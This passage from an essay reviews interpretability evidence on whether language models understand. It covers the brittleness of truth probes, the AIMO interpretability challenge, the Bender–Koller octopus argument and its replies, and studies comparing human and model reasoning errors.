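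perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

where the loss uses natural logarithms. Translation into French or Spanish also weakened the signal, although it did not raise perplexity. Negating the statements made almost no difference to one kind of probe. The signal weakened about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a correct answer was no sign of a robust representation.

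Larger models were not clearly better. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B. But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether a statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

The title is stronger than the evidence supports. The probes use only the activations at the statement's last token, and a model might hold the relevant information elsewhere or work it out later. Asking the model directly avoids this problem, and the results still got worse, so the weakness is not confined to the probes. Heavy typos may also just make the text hard to identify, as in Brittlebench. The study is strong evidence that truth probes are unreliable on unusual wording, but weaker evidence about what the model knows.

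A probe for valid reasoning has a similar weakness. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), the probe was applied to one layer of GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and was about 89% accurate on held-out solutions. The internal signal became unreliable when invalid reasoning led to a valid answer. A test on ordinary solutions would not have exposed this, because valid reasoning usually leads to a valid answer.

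### Larger models and an open competition

Researchers have seldom tested these methods on the most capable models. The question-forming models had about 19 million parameters. Huang and colleagues ran counterfactual simulation on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters but not on a 70-billion-parameter one, because it would have needed too much computing power. Researchers outside the companies that build the leading commercial models usually can't see those models' activations.

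Anthropic's study of how Claude decides where to end a line is one of the few examples from a commercial model. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers inspected attention patterns and then constructed a "visual illusion", an input designed to produce a particular mistake. This tests a mechanism well, but it covers only one narrow behaviour.

Findings from small models might carry over to larger ones in some respects. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs per size. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size, somewhat earlier in the larger models, but their location in the network was less consistent. A researcher might therefore expect a larger model to have a similar head but would still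 have to search for it. The largest model tested had only 410 million parameters, and these heads are much simpler than a mechanism for reasoning.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that aims to test prediction on stronger models and harder problems. It uses leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Each competitor submits a program that receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as rewording the problem or adding irrelevant information. The program must predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered versions. The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models.

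Their early baselines show how hard this is. On one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures vary by several percentage points between test sets. As with arithmetic in words, using the model's uncertainty was competitive with examining its internals in more detail.

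Štefánik and colleagues also give examples of frontier models failing on altered problems. Rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, and the round percentages suggest about ten attempts each, so Gemini's drop from six correct answers to three could easily be chance. The results are also purely behavioural and provide no evidence about the models' internals.

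According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* site, submissions closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December. No results seem to have appeared by 5 December. The rules let competitors use behavioural statistics as well as activations, so a program could win with a high score by measuring a model's uncertainty well, without identifying how the model solves any of the problems.

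## Does this structure amount to understanding?

In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The disagreement is partly about how models work and partly about what "understand" requires, so two researchers can agree about what a model computes and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

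### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text alone cannot teach a model what language means. They call the visible or audible side of language its form. Meaning, in their definition, is the relation between a form and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover that intention from it. Their argument has three premises:

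1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that connection.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

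Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two claims. The first is that the octopus doesn't know what its words refer to, and the second is that its answers will eventually reveal this. The second claim is a prediction about behaviour, and it now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models give usable advice on such questions. These models were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, but Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference. They reasoned that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, since people keep finding new things to say. Entity binding offers an alternative to memorising, since it lets a model answer questions about pairings nobody has written before.

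However, current models don't cleanly test Bender and Koller's argument. Its first premise, that a system learns only from form, is no longer true of these models, because many also learn from pictures and reinforcement learning scores their answers. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that go beyond form.

### Replies about reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the second premise. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it, and so is "perpetual motion machine", although none can exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on a particular kind of object, since a country could issue stamps made of glass or sell them entirely online. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery.

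Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory, because it locates a concept's meaning mainly in its relations to other concepts. Those relations influenced what people wrote, so a model might recover them from text, much as a physicist can infer gravity from the moon's movements. To check whether a model has done so, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing something, since it couldn't pick out a coconut, but they deny that this makes the word "coconut" meaningless to it.

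A thought experiment suggests that relations between concepts are not enough for reference. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, people reason about "water" exactly as we do, but their word refers to a different liquid. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) therefore looks to the linguistic community for the source of reference. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because their use of the name traces back to him through other speakers. A language model's use of the name might trace back to him in the same way.

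Belonging to a linguistic community may require certain intentions as well as the use of its words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the philosopher Hilary Putnam required such intentions, for example the intention to refer to the same stuff as other speakers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses this requirement to argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning on a given occasion and language models have no such intentions.

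In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give the example, expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helped determine what she said, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available.

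Experiments can partly test the premise that models lack such intentions. When a model writes "bat", its activations may distinguish the animal from the equipment and influence whether it mentions wings next. Researchers could use an interchange intervention to swap that information and check whether the continuation changes. Piantadosi and Hill hold that an internal state with the right conceptual role is enough to give an utterance a semantic intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the result and still deny that the state is an intention.

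### A reply from internal structure

Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained only on the text of Java programs could not learn to run them. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a related claim on a transformer with 350 million parameters. They trained it on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program followed five pairs of grids, which showed the world before and after the program ran but never in between. Given new pairs, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

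Jin and Rinard used probes on the model's activations as it wrote programs to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. The best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy. But a probe could compute these facts itself if the activations merely listed the commands. To test this, the researchers assigned the commands different meanings and trained new probes to recover the states that the programs would then produce. If the original probes had been computing the states themselves, the new ones should have been about as accurate. They were less accurate, which suggests that the model's activations reflected what the commands actually do.

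This result does not refute the Java example as stated, because Jin and Rinard's training data included the programs' inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller allow that such pairs could provide partial grounding, but only if developers had equipped the learner to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model received the grids as ordinary tokens and was trained only to predict the next token, so the result is good evidence against that requirement. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the tracked states to choose its commands, since probing alone can't show that. "Meaning" here is also limited to what a program does, and doesn't cover what a person wants to communicate.

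### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from a different idea, common among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

| Kind | What the model connects | Internal evidence required | Their main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature that responds to all of them, peaks only for that thing and influences the output | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
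| State-of-the-world | Facts about things, including facts that change | Learned links between features, or a representation that updates with events and guides predictions | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A compact circuit that also gives the right answer in cases the model has never seen | Addition on a clock face |

Unlike a mere response, a concept can also be applied wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features can meet this condition. Training selected the bridge feature because it helped the model deal with text about the bridge. The feature therefore has a function, and a model that describes itself as the bridge is misapplying the feature.

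For the third kind, principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the small network that memorised clock-face sums before it learned a general method. Researchers disabled the general circuit at different points in training to test how well the network did from memory alone, then disabled everything else to test the circuit by itself. Accuracy on new sums rose only as the network discarded its memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz don't count an induction head as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts.

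Beckmann and Queloz's standard for principled understanding may be too low. A pocket calculator also produces every sum by a compact procedure, and few people would say that it understands addition. They could reply that the network discovered its procedure from examples, but that concerns the circuit's history, not what it can do. They do distinguish using a principle learned in training from discovering a new one while solving a problem, and they considered language models weak at the second. The later scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have improved at it.

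### Good mechanisms among crude ones

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and vary greatly in quality. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, while another responds to the name by favouring basketball. Both pathways support the same answer here, but mechanisms can conflict when a model assesses a logical argument. Researchers found a circuit that processes an argument's logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

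Some evidence from whole models supports this picture. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers removed the parts of the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite text and to answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares a language model to a jury that works in relay, with each panel leaving notes on a shared table for later panels. The jury reaches a verdict, but no single part of the jury holds the understanding behind it. The analogy fits a model whose heads and layers all add to a common stream.

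Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture matters mainly because it affects how far we can trust a model. People also use heuristics, but they can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. A model may contain a sound principle that cruder mechanisms outweigh, so many correct answers give us less reason to trust its next one than they would if they came from a person.

### What a world model might leave out

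Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, question whether even an accurate world model would amount to human understanding. They argue only that having a world model is not enough, not that AI models can't understand.

One of their cases is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up after falling, so signals can travel around loops. The layout tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first one. The dominoes in another row fall only if the machine finds a divisor, so with 641 they never fall, because it is prime.

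Someone who tracked every domino could predict this perfectly. If asked why a domino in that row stayed standing, they could say that none of its neighbours fell, and explain the neighbours the same way. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which accounts for the whole pattern and would also hold for a machine built from other parts. If understanding the machine requires this explanation, a model could track every state of the machine without understanding it.

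Defenders of the theory could reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as a state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders could add a new abstract state whenever the theory failed to account for some kind of understanding.

That is a fair objection to a general theory of understanding, but not to a claim about a particular model. If a model that predicts which dominoes will fall represents primality and uses it, swapping the relevant activations between runs on 641 and 640 should change its prediction for the divisor row. If the model only simulates each domino, researchers should find no activations that represent primality. The two models would also behave differently on a machine with a new layout, where representing 641 as prime would still help but the old sequence of falls would not.

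The transformer that predicted orbits accurately without arriving at Newton's law shows that prediction and explanation can come apart in practice.

### When people make the same mistakes

Sceptics often cite errors caused by irrelevant details as evidence that models only match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether people make such errors too. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with a blank and two possible answers. One reads "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is … Ali", with the choices "North of" and "South of". The correct answer is "North of", because turning around doesn't move the painting. Some questions asked for an outcome and others for its cause. After exclusions, 142 people answered 55 questions each. The October 2026 version of the study covers 46 models.

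People were right 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, scored 61%. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question type, its preference for the right answer correlated strongly with human accuracy (r = 0.89). Both did better when Ali was south of a distant city than when Ali was south of a painting. Both also tended to predict effects where there were none. For example, they often answered that soup on the table would get warmer when Ali turned on the stove.

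Carelessness doesn't explain most of the human errors. In a second group, people often repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, and some wrote justifications for them. Small changes to a question also had large effects on the answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly.

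The stew result may not be a failure of reasoning, though, because a story that mentions stew and a stove gives readers reason to assume that Ali will heat the stew, just as a school problem that mentions five small kiwis gives pupils reason to use the number. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. Some of the agreement between people and models may therefore reflect shared assumptions about what a story leaves out.

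To examine the models' internals, the researchers changed each question in two ways. Replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes the content but not the right answer, while replacing "North" with "South" changes both the relation and the answer. They then copied each attention head's activations from the changed question into a run on the original. They classed a head as content-sensitive if this had a larger effect when the content had changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it had a larger effect when the relation had changed.

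The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. Disabling the most content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the match with human answers, while disabling the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling random ones. This pattern held on average across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models answer like people because the models match patterns, and suggest that people also match patterns.

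This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Human accuracy varied with content, so heads chosen for their sensitivity to content were likely to help predict human accuracy anyway. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where disabling them may deprive later layers of basic information about the question. The random heads came from the whole model, so they don't control for this. Random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison.

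### Do shared failures count against models?

Studdiford and Lupyan's argument concerns three claims that can't all be true:

1. A system whose answers change with irrelevant details isn't really reasoning.
2. People's answers change with irrelevant details.
3. People really reason.

The experiment supports the second claim, and almost no one would reject the third, so we have to reject the first. Lupyan made the same point in an earlier study with a simpler task. People who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes misjudge 798 as odd, but this mistake doesn't show that they lack the rule.

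A model's errors can count against it even when people share them, because the same error can have different causes. Models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce common human mistakes because those mistakes are likely text. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the match between model and human errors remained after they controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for GPT-2's predictions. This rules out the simplest kinds of imitation, but a larger model could have learned subtler patterns in what people tend to say.

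Whether people and models can correct their errors also matters. Someone who says the painting is now south of Ali can usually see the mistake when asked to picture the room. A useful follow-up would give people and models the same hint, then compare how many errors each corrects and whether the correction carries over to the next question.

Whether people use a rule also has no bearing on whether it is a shortcut. The rule that food gets warmer whenever a stove is on will fail when the food is elsewhere, whoever uses it. If people use the rule too, that is a reason not to conclude from the error that a model understands nothing, but it doesn't make the model's answers more reliable.

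Human-like errors can't be a requirement for understanding either. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, both well above people, and their answers resembled human ones less. It would be odd to conclude that the models understood the situations less because they made fewer mistakes. The researchers did not examine these models' internals, so they could not tell whether the higher scores came from more abstract representations or from better pattern matching.

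### Disputes about facts and about a word

Knowing all of the octopus's computations and every answer it would give would settle one kind of dispute but not the other. It would show whether Bender and Koller are right to predict that the octopus will be unable to help A. But they could still say that the octopus doesn't understand "coconut", because it has never connected the word to a coconut, and Piantadosi and Hill could still say that it partly understands the word. No further experiment would settle this, because the disagreement would be about whether understanding requires reference.

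Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers can find out. These include whether training on text alone leads a model to track the states the text describes, whether a model that predicts the dominoes represents primality, and whether a particular answer came from a general circuit or a set of cruder mechanisms.

Researchers disagree about how far internal methods can settle such questions. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these methods are too fragile to show whether models have states like beliefs or intentions, and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. Some truth probes work less well when a statement is reworded, which supports their worry. But behaviour alone can't distinguish two programs that always give the same output, so finding out which mechanism a model uses still requires internal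 evidence.

"Understanding" has no agreed definition, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine can have it on one account and lack it on another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes two terms. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, while human-like understanding also involves a body and experience. The paper attributes only the first to language models. This distinction removes some confusion, but functional understanding still comes in degrees. A model can use a fact appropriately in one task and ignore it in the next. For example, it can state that a car wash requires a car and still recommend walking there.

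The word "understands" matters in practice because people use it to predict what someone can do. A student who explains one proof well can usually handle a variation on it. Beckmann and Queloz warn that the same behaviour may not justify this prediction about a language model, which can store far more memorised answers and shortcuts than a person can. Saying which changes to a fraction problem a model can handle is therefore more informative than saying that it "understands" fractions.
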